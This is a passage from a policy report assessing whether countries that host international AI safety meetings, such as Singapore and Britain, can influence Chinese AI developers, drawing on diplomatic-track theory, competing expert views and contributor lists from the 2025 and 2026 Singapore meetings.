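# Whether middle powers that host AI safety dialogues can influence Chinese AI companies

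## Middle powers, their meetings and the Chinese companies

Since 2023, Britain, South Korea and Singapore have hosted international meetings on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Canada has helped to support and staff the work. Chinese and Western experts attend these meetings, and some go on to write joint reports. American and Chinese companies lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and none of these four countries does. A government without a frontier company has to influence foreign ones if it wants frontier AI to be safer, and hosting meetings is one of the few ways it can reach those in China. It is unclear whether hosting affects what the Chinese companies do or only puts foreign officials and scientists in touch with Chinese academics.

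### What counts as a middle power

Diplomats have used the term "middle power" for decades without agreeing on a definition. In AI the meaning is narrower: a state with diplomatic and scientific weight that does not lead in frontier AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) likewise describes countries with real institutions and industry "but without frontier AI development capability". The phrase came into fashion early in 2026, after Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at Davos. India's government then took it up as a theme of its AI summit that February, as Alanoca and Okolo (2026) recount in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*

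Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises middle powers on gaining more control over the AI they use. Its table of countries lists Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea as middle powers and puts the United States and China under a separate heading, "AI superpowers". On the 2024 Global AI Index, which ranks 83 countries by AI capacity, Singapore comes third, Britain fourth, South Korea sixth and Canada eighth. But the United States and China are well ahead. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese ones and eight Korean ones, figures repeated in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said at her own government's meeting that countries like hers "may not control the frontiers of AI development" and might never do so (Teo, *Opening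 Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026).

Britain's status as a middle power is disputed. Seely (2026), a former Conservative MP, sorts the world into superpowers, major powers, middle powers, the rest and struggling states, and he puts Britain among the major powers with France, Germany, Japan, India and Brazil. He considers a definition of "middle power" that includes both Japan and New Zealand too elastic to mean anything. Morris makes a scholarly version of the case in *How Great is Britain?*, starting from the theorist Hedley Bull, for whom a great power needs first-rank military strength and special rights and duties that others recognise. Morris argues that Britain, which has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, does better on that test than most people suppose.

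British officials are inconsistent about whether Britain is a middle power. In April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke of working with "other so-called middle power nations", which implies that Britain is one (Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Twelve days earlier, she had called it one of the top three countries for AI (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). Two former ambassadors to the UN were gloomier when they spoke to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that June. Sir Mark Lyall Grant described Britain as a "large medium-sized country", and Sir John Sawers said that people abroad "are just less interested in the British view these days" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

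Most of this dispute concerns armies, alliances and history, and this report does not need to settle it. Britain's position in frontier AI is clearer. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, is based in London, but an American company owns it. Britain therefore fits the narrow definition, whatever its rank in other respects.

### Convening, and the three tracks of diplomacy

Convening means hosting, funding or staffing a meeting or joint report, without the power to bind participants. A convener still decides whom to invite, what goes on the agenda and often who writes the first draft. Even Seely, who is impatient with talk of middle powers, agrees that convening power is part of Britain's strength, and he attributes it to the country's unusually wide range of alliances.

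Middle powers' influence also has clear limits. After the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, diplomats had a plan for linking the many existing forums. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the plan but acknowledges that it "cannot impose binding constraints on the US or China". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that because great powers cannot credibly check one another's AI capabilities or promises, a technically able state with trusted institutions, such as South Korea, Singapore or India, can certify, mediate and translate between them. But this would be influence over dealings between governments, and it reaches a company only if a government passes a demand on or the company's own people take it up.

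Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" according to who is in the room, and NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* sets out the usual definitions.

Track I is official: ministers, diplomats or heads of state speak for their governments. In September 2026 the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Later that month the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two governments on advanced AI, according to SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

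Track 1.5 dialogues are less formal meetings of officials and private experts. Between 2004 and 2019, for instance, Chinese and American officials, military officers and think-tank staff discussed nuclear weapons in such meetings.

Only private experts take part in Track II talks. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II talks that later became official negotiations.

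Unofficial talks let people speak more freely and can continue when governments have stopped speaking to each other, but they carry no official weight. Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) add that such talks work best with some connection to official policy. They use the term "transfer mechanisms" for the briefings, memos and articles that take ideas from the meeting to people with authority.

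That idea matters for AI because practitioners devised the tracks for conflicts between states, and companies do not fit neatly into them. An engineer from Alibaba at a Track II meeting counts as a private expert, just as a professor does. She has to pass what she hears on to her managers before it can affect a product. A professor's route is longer, because he may have to persuade a ministry to write a rule that the company must then obey. Either route can fail at any point, and outsiders will seldom see where.

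### The venues

The first two of the meetings that matter most here took place in the same week in autumn 2023. Just before Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, a group of senior scientists met privately near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The summit produced a declaration backed by 28 countries and the European Union, according to EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*.

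| Venue | Date | Host or organiser | Closest track | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | October 2023 (near Oxford), March 2024 (Beijing), September 2024 (Venice), July 2025 (Shanghai) | Safe AI Forum and partners | Track II | Joint statements by scientists |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | Track I, with companies present | Bletchley Declaration; mandate for the International AI Safety Report |
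| Seoul summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Track I, with companies present | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments") |
| International AI Safety Report | First edition January 2025; second edition 3 February 2026 | Yoshua Bengio as chair; secretariat in Britain and Canada | Track 1.5 | Reviews of the scientific evidence |
| First Singapore Exchange | 26 April 2025 | Singapore | Track 1.5 | Singapore Consensus, May 2025 |
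| Second Singapore Exchange | 17–19 May 2026 | Singapore | Track 1.5 | Second Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |

The labels in the fourth column are approximate. IDAIS is private, but after its Shanghai meeting the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that governments nominate its advisory panel, but the experts who write it have full discretion over the content.

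The Singapore Exchange, formally the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, is the venue where company staff, academics and officials mix most freely. Its first meeting lasted one day and drew over 100 people, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. Each meeting has led to a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) stress that the list is "not a policy document". It recommends problems for researchers to work on and places no obligations on companies.

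### The Chinese developers and who commands them

The best-known Chinese commercial developers have varied backgrounds. Alibaba is a large online retail and cloud computing company that also builds the Qwen models. ByteDance created TikTok. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Zhipu out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot is a start-up known for its Kimi models. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download, run and modify the models.

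Besides the companies, China has state-backed laboratories, most notably Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They do research and may also build models, but selling models is not their main business. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which often sends people to the same meetings, is a think tank under the industry ministry, not a developer.

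The categories of company and university overlap. IDAIS lists Tang Jie, who signed its Venice statement, as both chief scientist of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua, so someone counting attendees by affiliation could fairly put him in either group.

The owners of Chinese AI companies can direct them by replacing managers or withholding money. Large customers have some influence because they can take their business elsewhere. Foreign users of downloaded models probably have much less. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, and a developer loses little revenue when a user who pays nothing stops using its model.

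The Chinese party and state have the strongest hold on Chinese AI companies, with powers that no foreign host has. Chatham House describes China's approach to AI as putting regime stability, public safety and control over data and models first. Companies that store data in China must give the state access to it. The Straits Times writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that if an AI system went out of control, Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and detain those responsible.

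The state also has its own views on safety. SCSP reports that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control. A host will have an easier time asking Chinese companies for something Beijing already favours, but it will also find it harder to show that its request made any difference.

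### Access and leverage

Access is the ability to meet and talk with people in or near a company, while leverage is the ability to make the company do something it would not otherwise do. Access may lead to leverage, but many people have had long, friendly contact with a company without changing anything about it.

Brookings gives two clear examples of leverage, both involving American companies. The European Union has changed the behaviour of large US technology firms because those firms want to sell in its market. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. In each case, a public authority controlled something the company needed, either access to customers or legal permission to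 operate.

Kendall means this kind of power when she says that a country seeking "true leverage" must become an indispensable partner in the world's technology. A conference host has almost no leverage by that standard. The definition above is a little broader because it does not require a threat. If an engineer learns of a better test at a meeting, and her company uses it and drops a risky release because of the result, the meeting has changed the company's decision by persuasion. That should count as influence, though it is much harder to prove than the effect of a legal order.

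### A scale of five steps

Between a seat at a meeting and a changed product lie several intermediate stages:

1. The company's staff attend.
2. The company helps to write a text.
3. It signs a promise.
4. It publishes a procedure or a test result.
5. It changes a decision about training or releasing a model.

Attendance provides only access. Helping with a text takes some effort, but contributors can agree on research priorities without committing their employers to anything. A signature commits the company at least on paper, as it did for the companies that signed the Seoul commitments and for the 17 Chinese companies whose voluntary pledge, coordinated by a Chinese industry alliance, China Daily mentions. Publication goes further, because outsiders can then compare what a company promised with what it did. A changed decision on training or release is the clearest sign of leverage, since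 the company usually loses time, money or customers by making it.

Companies can reach the steps out of order. One that has never attended a foreign meeting may hold back a model because a Chinese regulator told it to, which puts it on the fifth step with no help from any host. Judging a host's influence at any step therefore requires estimating what the company would have done anyway. Useful evidence includes what the company had planned before the meeting, whether similar companies that stayed away did the same thing, and whether a new Chinese rule or a large customer gave it another reason to act. Companies also rarely announce the releases they have called off, so a lack of public evidence for the fifth step is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

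Suppose Lantern, an invented company in Hangzhou, plans to publish the weights of its largest model on 1 September. In May it sends two safety researchers to a meeting in Singapore. The hosts now have contacts at Lantern, but the company is still building the same model on the same schedule.

In June the two researchers help draft a paragraph on testing open models by deliberately retraining them to cause harm, a priority in the real 2026 Consensus. Lantern's managers may never read the paragraph. It may also only record an opinion the researchers have held for years.

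In July, Lantern's chief executive signs a promise to run such a test before every release. The promise adds little if Chinese regulators have already circulated a draft rule with the same requirement; otherwise, it looks like progress.

In August, Lantern publishes its method and result, so outsiders can finally examine them. The model gives useful answers to 5 of 100 dangerous questions as built, and to 60 after retraining. But if three rivals that didn't attend the Singapore meeting publish similar tests in the same week, a common cause in China becomes a likelier explanation for Lantern's publication than the meeting.

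On 28 August Lantern decides to keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own servers, where it can screen requests. This is the fifth step, in which the company changes a decision about release and loses some developers to a competitor as a result.

How much credit Singapore deserves depends on why Lantern changed its plan. If a regulator telephoned on 27 August and ordered the change, Beijing had the leverage, and the meeting contributed a test at most. If no regulator or customer intervened, and Lantern's internal memos show that the researchers brought the test back from Singapore and the board acted on the result, then without the meeting, Lantern would have released the weights on 1 September. In that case the meeting had leverage, even though the host could neither reward nor punish anyone. Real cases are likely to fall between these two, and outsiders will usually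 have to judge them without the memos.

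## Three views of what hosting can achieve

People who follow AI diplomacy disagree about whether a meeting in Singapore or London can change what a company in Hangzhou does. Some think a good host can influence companies directly. Others think the influence is indirect: the Chinese government picks up an idea from abroad and then tells companies to act on it. Sceptics think the host gets little beyond the conversation itself. Few of these people were writing about Chinese companies in particular, so their arguments have to be extended to cover Alibaba or DeepSeek, and some extend better than others.

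### Hosting can move companies directly

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, helped plan the first Singapore Exchange in April 2025. Two months earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Davies reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Tegmark thought Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore's government had been clever to correct it. Tegmark said the companies came because they wanted to share their safety concerns, and "they don't have to share their secret sauce".

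The companies he named were OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was explaining why American developers attend. He also hoped governments would later treat AI like biotechnology, where new drugs have to pass trials. He was enthusiastic about hosting, but he expected AI safety to depend heavily on national law as well.

His argument extends to Chinese companies only with the added premise that the host is neutral. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing is willing to discuss AI risks but wants an equal seat when countries set standards. Singapore can offer that more easily than Washington can. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe described Singapore as having "deep commercial and diplomatic ties to both the U.S. and China", and asked whether it could keep scientific channels open between them. Digital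 Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) has the transcript.

The size of the meeting may matter too. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the Delhi summit. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published that week, called the summit too crowded to produce an agreement. It put more hope in small expert meetings backed by "consensus-building states, like Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland". It argued that people on both sides of a political divide find the results easier to trust when scientists lead such meetings.

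A neutral venue might bring rivals together, but supporters of hosting also need to explain why rivals would share anything there. They point to "areas of mutual interest", which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. For AI, it suggests sharing verification methods, risk management standards, and thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

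Bengio and colleagues kept the comparison in the 2026 edition but slightly changed the definition of an area of mutual interest, which is now one where developers run little risk by collaborating. This is a weaker claim, since an activity can be harmless to a company without being worth its time. They also exclude sensitive intellectual property. But they add a commercial reason to cooperate, which is that a few well-publicised accidents can put people off the technology everywhere, no matter where they happen.

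Suppose a serious accident at one AI company would cost each of its rivals $1 billion, because it would scare customers and lead governments to bring in new rules. One company has a test that would help a rival cut its yearly chance of such an accident from 3% to 2%. Giving the test away would save the company an average of $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion). It should share the test if keeping it secret would earn less than that, even if the rival gives nothing in return.

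However, the saving depends on what the rival does with the test. Suppose the test shows that the rival's next model is dangerous, and that delaying the model would cost the rival $300 million. The accident would cost the rival $5 billion, so making it one percentage point less likely is worth $50 million to the rival. Because that is less than the cost of the delay, the rival releases the model anyway, and the first company saves nothing. Mutual interest is therefore a good argument for sharing safety research, but a much weaker reason to expect companies to act on the results when doing so is expensive.

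Bengio and colleagues partly concede this, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". The aviation comparison has the same gap, because Boeing and Airbus share safety information in an industry where public authorities can ground unsafe aircraft, and a conference host has no such power over a model.

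Foreign customers could supply some of the missing incentive. Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, told the Delhi panel that without public trust "even the most powerful AI tools will struggle to gain broad adoption". Bengio and colleagues likewise list worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help. Neither was speaking of Chinese companies, but by the same reasoning a Chinese developer that wants to sell to a bank in Jakarta or a hospital in Dubai has to overcome doubts about its products. Being seen at a respected safety meeting may help.

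It is uncertain how much hosting would help. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting of the Brookings Institution's Forum for Cooperation on AI, where specialists spoke on condition of anonymity. Some said that several firms were turning to Chinese models because American ones were harder to obtain or afford. Buyers who choose a model for its price may not ask which conferences its maker attended. A company can also get most of the reputational benefit by attending, without changing its product.

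Shared standards would give exporters a more practical reason to take part. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, illustrated this to the Delhi panel with an example from her earlier work on the country's airport. An Airbus A380 disturbs the air so much that the next aircraft must wait to take off, and only research and testing can establish a safe gap. If every country chose a different gap, airlines would struggle. By analogy, an AI company selling in twenty countries would rather pass one safety test than twenty, and would like some say in how that test is designed.

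Singapore's officials claim less for their meetings than some of their admirers do. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's AI website, staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority call the Consensus a research roadmap, a common language for countries working together, and a "living document" that they will revise. They hope developers will use it, but they do not say that any company has changed a product because of it. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on China that countries with different rules could still find common ground on testing and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

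Donahoe went further, arguing that middle powers could shape AI practice worldwide through "pooled resources, market leverage, normative influence, and regulatory innovation". Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, told the same panel that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. Both may be right, but a government controls market access and regulation whether or not it hosts dialogues. Of the four means Donahoe listed, only normative influence, or influence over what people regard as acceptable conduct, comes mainly from hosting.

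### Hosting works through the Chinese state

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in detail how ideas from foreign meetings enter Chinese policy, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They write that academics in China's system are often the "main conduits for policy ideas" because many advise senior leaders and also know their foreign colleagues well.

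The main example for this view is Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, to which the British government invited China despite strong criticism. Chinese scientists and officials heard Britain and the United States announce the first government institutes for AI safety, and some of the scientists went home wanting China to have one too. The invitation to such a high-level summit also made severe AI risk a more legitimate subject in Beijing, where officials could now treat it as a possible policy priority, though one below economic growth. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. By February 2025 a group of these experts had launched China's AI safety association.

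Ideas from a foreign meeting can reach the Chinese government through a single person. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for example, sat on the committee that planned the first Singapore Exchange and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. If he comes back from Singapore convinced that developers should run a certain test, he can tell people who have the power to require it.

The Chinese state can certainly change what companies do once it decides to. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, points to the crackdown of 2020 to 2023. The crackdown wiped trillions of dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies and ended with Alibaba split into six. In a milder case in 2026, the US Commerce Department allowed about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy up to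 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The firms wanted the chips, but Beijing issued guidance against the purchases, and that was enough to stop them. No chips had shipped when Muhammad Amir of Deakin University described the episode in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*.

Singer and colleagues are less confident that the state will use this power for the kind of safety that foreign hosts care about. They suspect that Beijing backed the new association largely to gain a place in international discussions. By June 2025, when they published, the experts' foreign contacts had not led to substantial domestic rules on severe risks. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess their models, but mainly to keep them from producing politically sensitive content. Officials also softened the draft before adopting it, because they wanted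 to encourage innovation. A host's idea would need approval from the same officials, who are likely to drop whatever might slow growth.

Britain's Bletchley summit also came too late to have introduced these concerns to China. Some Chinese scientists were worrying about catastrophic AI risk in the late 2010s. In 2021, two years before the summit, an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. The summit may have strengthened the position of people who already held this view. That still counts as influence, but over an argument inside China that others had started.

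By August 2026 there was some sign that a foreign text had influenced Chinese law. Participants in the Brookings forum said that Chinese AI law now contains three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Tanner and colleagues summarise the remark without naming the speakers or the law. If the remark is right, a report that Britain and Canada help to staff has shaped how Chinese officials classify AI risks. Companies may not have to do anything new as a result, since legislators can adopt a category of risk without requiring much under it.

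None of these writers claims that the state is the only route to a Chinese company. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer and his co-authors describe good practice spreading through "locally grown institutions", a phrase that could include a laboratory or an industry body. The Brookings participants thought that Chinese companies talk about superintelligence much as American ones do, while Chinese policy is mainly about getting AI into wide use. If so, the companies are presumably getting some ideas directly from abroad. The strict version, in which companies move only when the state tells them to, is still worth testing because it implies that hosts should focus on inviting scholars and officials, and not worry much about which people come from companies such as Alibaba.

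### Hosting buys conversation only

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and a co-author of *The Race Worth Winning*, makes the most direct case against expecting more. Many AI safety advocates believe middle powers can influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls that belief "untenable in the world as it is today".

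Leicht is skeptical for several reasons, the most obvious being that middle powers lack power. He wrote in an earlier essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, that their governments know less about AI than the great powers they want to restrain and have "no leverage and no technocratic edge". Their proposals may also look like a trick to help them catch up. And an agreement worth having would require inspecting closely guarded models, which neither Washington nor Beijing is eager to allow.

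Another reason is that AI has become too prominent. Foreign rules have the best chance, he argues, when mid-level officials settle the details and politicians aren't paying attention. The European Union's privacy law succeeded this way. AI rules no longer can, because leaders now see AI as a matter of national strength. He is writing chiefly about America, but the point applies to China too. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive had been invited to meet both the premier and Xi Jinping, as Singer and colleagues note. A company that national leaders watch so closely has little freedom or need to take direction from a foreign host.

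Just before the Delhi summit, Leicht predicted in *What AI Summits Are For* that the great powers would "fight off any attempts" by outsiders to set the pace of AI. He thought a summit could still help governments compare national plans and arrange trade deals, but would produce "empty words" if it went badly.

Others reach similar conclusions by asking what a government needs to bind a developer. Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* calls this capacity "governance reach", which includes legal jurisdiction, the authority to enforce rules, and enough market and geopolitical weight to stop companies from evading them. Singapore has none of these over a model that a company trains and releases in China. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) adds that middle powers do not control chip supply chains, the largest cloud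 platforms or the leading laboratories.

Amir applies the same reasoning to Australia, which has hosted dialogues, drafted principles and signed declarations. He argues that such work is effective while governments can still be persuaded about the rules, but achieves much less once they are settling matters through export licences and limits on chips. Chesterman makes the general point that those with "the greatest interest have the least leverage". He was writing before the EU passed its AI Act, but his description of small jurisdictions as following rules made by others fits most conference hosts today.

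Dependence may also make hosts less willing to press their guests, since a government that hopes to buy a company's models has a reason not to embarrass it. According to Chatham House, anxiety about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less keen on strict governance. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

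A company commits to little by taking part, because the texts bind nobody. Contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers, so the company gives up only the price of a plane ticket and a few days of a researcher's time. According to the mutual-interest argument, companies will cooperate because so little is required of them. A sceptic can reply that, for the same reason, taking part doesn't show what else a company would give up, and high attendance is consistent with both views.

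This pessimism is less convincing when applied to China. Much of Leicht's case concerns American voters, domestic politics and the likelihood of US retaliation. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he says that he is not a China expert and will not discuss the country's internal incentives. Beijing has at times wanted foreign recognition as a responsible AI power, which the current American administration has shown less sign of wanting. A host can give or withhold that recognition, which gives it a little leverage.

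Some hosts also have more leverage than others. Amir lists South Korea and Singapore, along with Japan and the Netherlands, among the countries with real leverage in chips, advanced manufacturing and digital infrastructure. Leicht agrees that countries with a strong place in the chip supply chain could affect AI development, although he thinks using that power would be economic suicide. More recently, in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he has urged middle powers to build their own frontier models together. In each case, the leverage would come from what a country makes, so the country would not need to host a conference to use it.

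Leicht does see a role for middle powers in the traditional work of hosting. He expects serious AI agreements to be made hurriedly after a disaster, and he thinks many of them will depend on middle powers to negotiate and provide neutral ground. If he is right, a meeting that changes nothing at a company this year might still matter later, because the people who have to settle a crisis will already know one another. That would be a real benefit, but a different one from influencing what Chinese companies do now.

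### Four questions that separate the views

In all three views, Chinese experts will attend meetings and the meetings will produce documents. The views differ on what happens next.

| Question | If hosts move companies directly | If influence runs through the state | If hosting buys conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies take part? | Yes, and they send people with a say over products | They may, but scholars and officials matter more | Yes, as long as it costs them nothing |
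| Do they adopt the texts? | Companies use them without an official prompt | Ministries and standards bodies use them first | Companies repeat the general language and skip the costly parts |
| Does their practice change? | Companies that attended change before those that stayed away | Most companies change together, after an official instruction | Companies do what they had already planned |
| Does the host matter? | Yes, because rivals would not have met elsewhere | Only if the meeting gave Chinese advisers something they could not get otherwise | Hardly, because another venue would have had the same result |

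Company participation is the easiest evidence to check, since organisers publish names, but it is also the least decisive, because a company's presence is consistent with all three views. Absence is more informative. If commercial developers stay away even when attending requires little of them, the host cannot influence them directly through the dialogue, though it could still influence them through scholars and ministries.

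Adoption of the texts is harder to judge, because similar wording in a Chinese document may mean that the drafters copied a foreign one or that both groups had read the same research. The order of events helps, since a company's adoption of a recommendation before any ministry mentions it supports the case for direct influence, while later adoption supports the case for the state route. The Chinese companies' voluntary pledge is hard to classify because the industry alliance behind it sits between the companies and the government.

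If a Chinese company made a costly change to its practices after a meeting, without an order from Beijing, that would be the strongest evidence against the sceptical view. Even then, the host might deserve little of the credit. Chinese researchers read foreign papers, use foreign software and talk to foreign colleagues throughout the year, so the idea might have reached the company without the meeting.

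## Who attended the Singapore meetings in 2025 and 2026

No commercial developer from mainland China appears among the contributors to Singapore's first meeting on AI safety, in April 2025. Four appear among the contributors to the second, in May 2026, along with a Chinese company that specialises in AI security. This change matters because hosts could influence Chinese companies directly only if the companies attended. How much it matters depends on who came and what they did there.

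### The two lists

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus list their contributors and where they work. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) coordinated the writing of the first edition, which the previous section cited under its planners, Song and colleagues. It lists 113 people, counting each person once. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists 120. These lists are close to attendance lists, though not identical to them. The organisers' participant page for the first meeting, SCAI (2025), has 111 entries.

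The table below sorts the contributors by employer. "China" means the mainland and "the West" means North America and Europe, so the table leaves out the Singaporean hosts and people from Japan, South Korea, India and elsewhere. Anyone with two employers counts under the first. The figures for Western non-profits could be off by two or three because some of those groups are hard to classify.

| Type of employer | China 2025 | China 2026 | West 2025 | West 2026 |
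|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 8 | 5 | 23 | 10 |
| State-backed laboratories and academies | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Government bodies | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-profits and similar groups | 2 | 4 | about 23 | about 31 |
| Large commercial developers | 0 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Other companies | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 22 | about 71 | about 54 |

All eight contributors from Chinese universities in 2025 worked at Tsinghua. The other seven contributors from Chinese institutions came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (two), Shanghai AI Lab (two), the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI (two) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (one). No contributor came from a Chinese company. The closest was Hongjiang Zhang, co-founder and chairman of WIZ.AI, which is based in Singapore.

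Western developers at the meeting included Google DeepMind with four contributors, OpenAI and Microsoft with two each, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI with one each. Euronews (2025) named OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the leading companies present, but did not name any Chinese companies.

The five company contributors from China in 2026 were Liu Dapeng of Alibaba, Sunny Yuqing Sun of ByteDance, Yang Xiaofang of Ant Group, Xiao Yajun of Huawei and Tian Tian of RealAI. Ant Group is a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, and Huawei makes telecoms equipment and chips. Both also build AI models. RealAI is the security specialist, so the table lists it under "other companies". Liu Bo and Hu Naying came from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry.

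DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent, four of the best-known Chinese developers, are missing from both lists. The organisers have not said whom they invited, so these companies may have declined or never been asked. The first three matter most to a host that worries about frontier models, since building models is their main business. Alibaba, Ant and Huawei have large older businesses, with foreign customers and staff used to international technical meetings.

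The large Chinese developers had four contributors in 2026, close to their Western rivals' six. But each Chinese company had only one, and an organisation with one contributor can easily drop off the list, as the Beijing Academy and xAI did in 2026 after having one each in 2025.

Turnover was even higher among individuals. Only five of the 15 Chinese contributors from 2025 returned in 2026: Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, and Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Shanghai AI Lab had two contributors in 2025 and five in 2026, all five of them new. None of the 11 people from large Western developers returned for the same company, though Dan Hendrycks, who appeared for xAI in 2025, returned for the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The people who attended both meetings were mostly academics, officials and non-profit staff, so few company employees had the repeated contact that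 supporters of hosting often expect to build personal trust.

Alibaba and Tencent had both attended a middle power's AI safety event before 2026, Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Alibaba was therefore willing to attend such events two and a half years before it appeared on Singapore's list in 2026, so its absence in 2025 needs a more specific explanation than general reluctance. The first Singapore meeting lasted only a day and had a largely academic agenda, which may be enough to explain it.

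### What the company contributors do

The 2026 list gives employers but no job titles, so it does not show whether a contributor could delay a model's release or only advise on it. The 2025 participant page, by contrast, described Johannes Heidecke as OpenAI's head of safety systems and Chaochao Lu as the lead of safe AI at Shanghai AI Lab.

Liu Dapeng is the easiest of the five to trace, because someone with the same name and employer has published proposals for technical standards on AI agents, discussed below. This suggests that he specializes in standards. Standards specialists can be influential, since engineers across a company may have to follow the standards they help write, but they would not normally decide whether Alibaba releases its next Qwen model.

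None of the five companies appears to have published a statement about the meeting, although a company that wanted a reputation for safety among foreign customers would have an obvious reason to advertise its attendance. The companies may still have had that motive and promoted themselves privately. But without public statements, outsiders cannot hold them to anything they said there.

In her opening speech, Teo called on companies to treat safety as more than an afterthought, and to tell governments and the public what their systems can do, where they fall short and what safeguards they have. She also asked companies to work with governments in areas such as real-world testing. She set no deadline or penalty. Teo also announced a Singaporean programme to accredit independent AI testers, so that organisations using AI know whose tests to trust. If Singaporean banks or hospitals began to demand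 those tests, a Chinese supplier would have a commercial reason to pass them. Singapore would then have leverage over the supplier's sales there, whether or not the supplier had attended a conference.

### How participants shaped the texts

Tegmark and colleagues report that an eight-member planning committee drafted the first Consensus before the participants arrived, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The organisers sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds in response to comments made in writing and at the meeting. The second edition went through the same stages, starting from the first.

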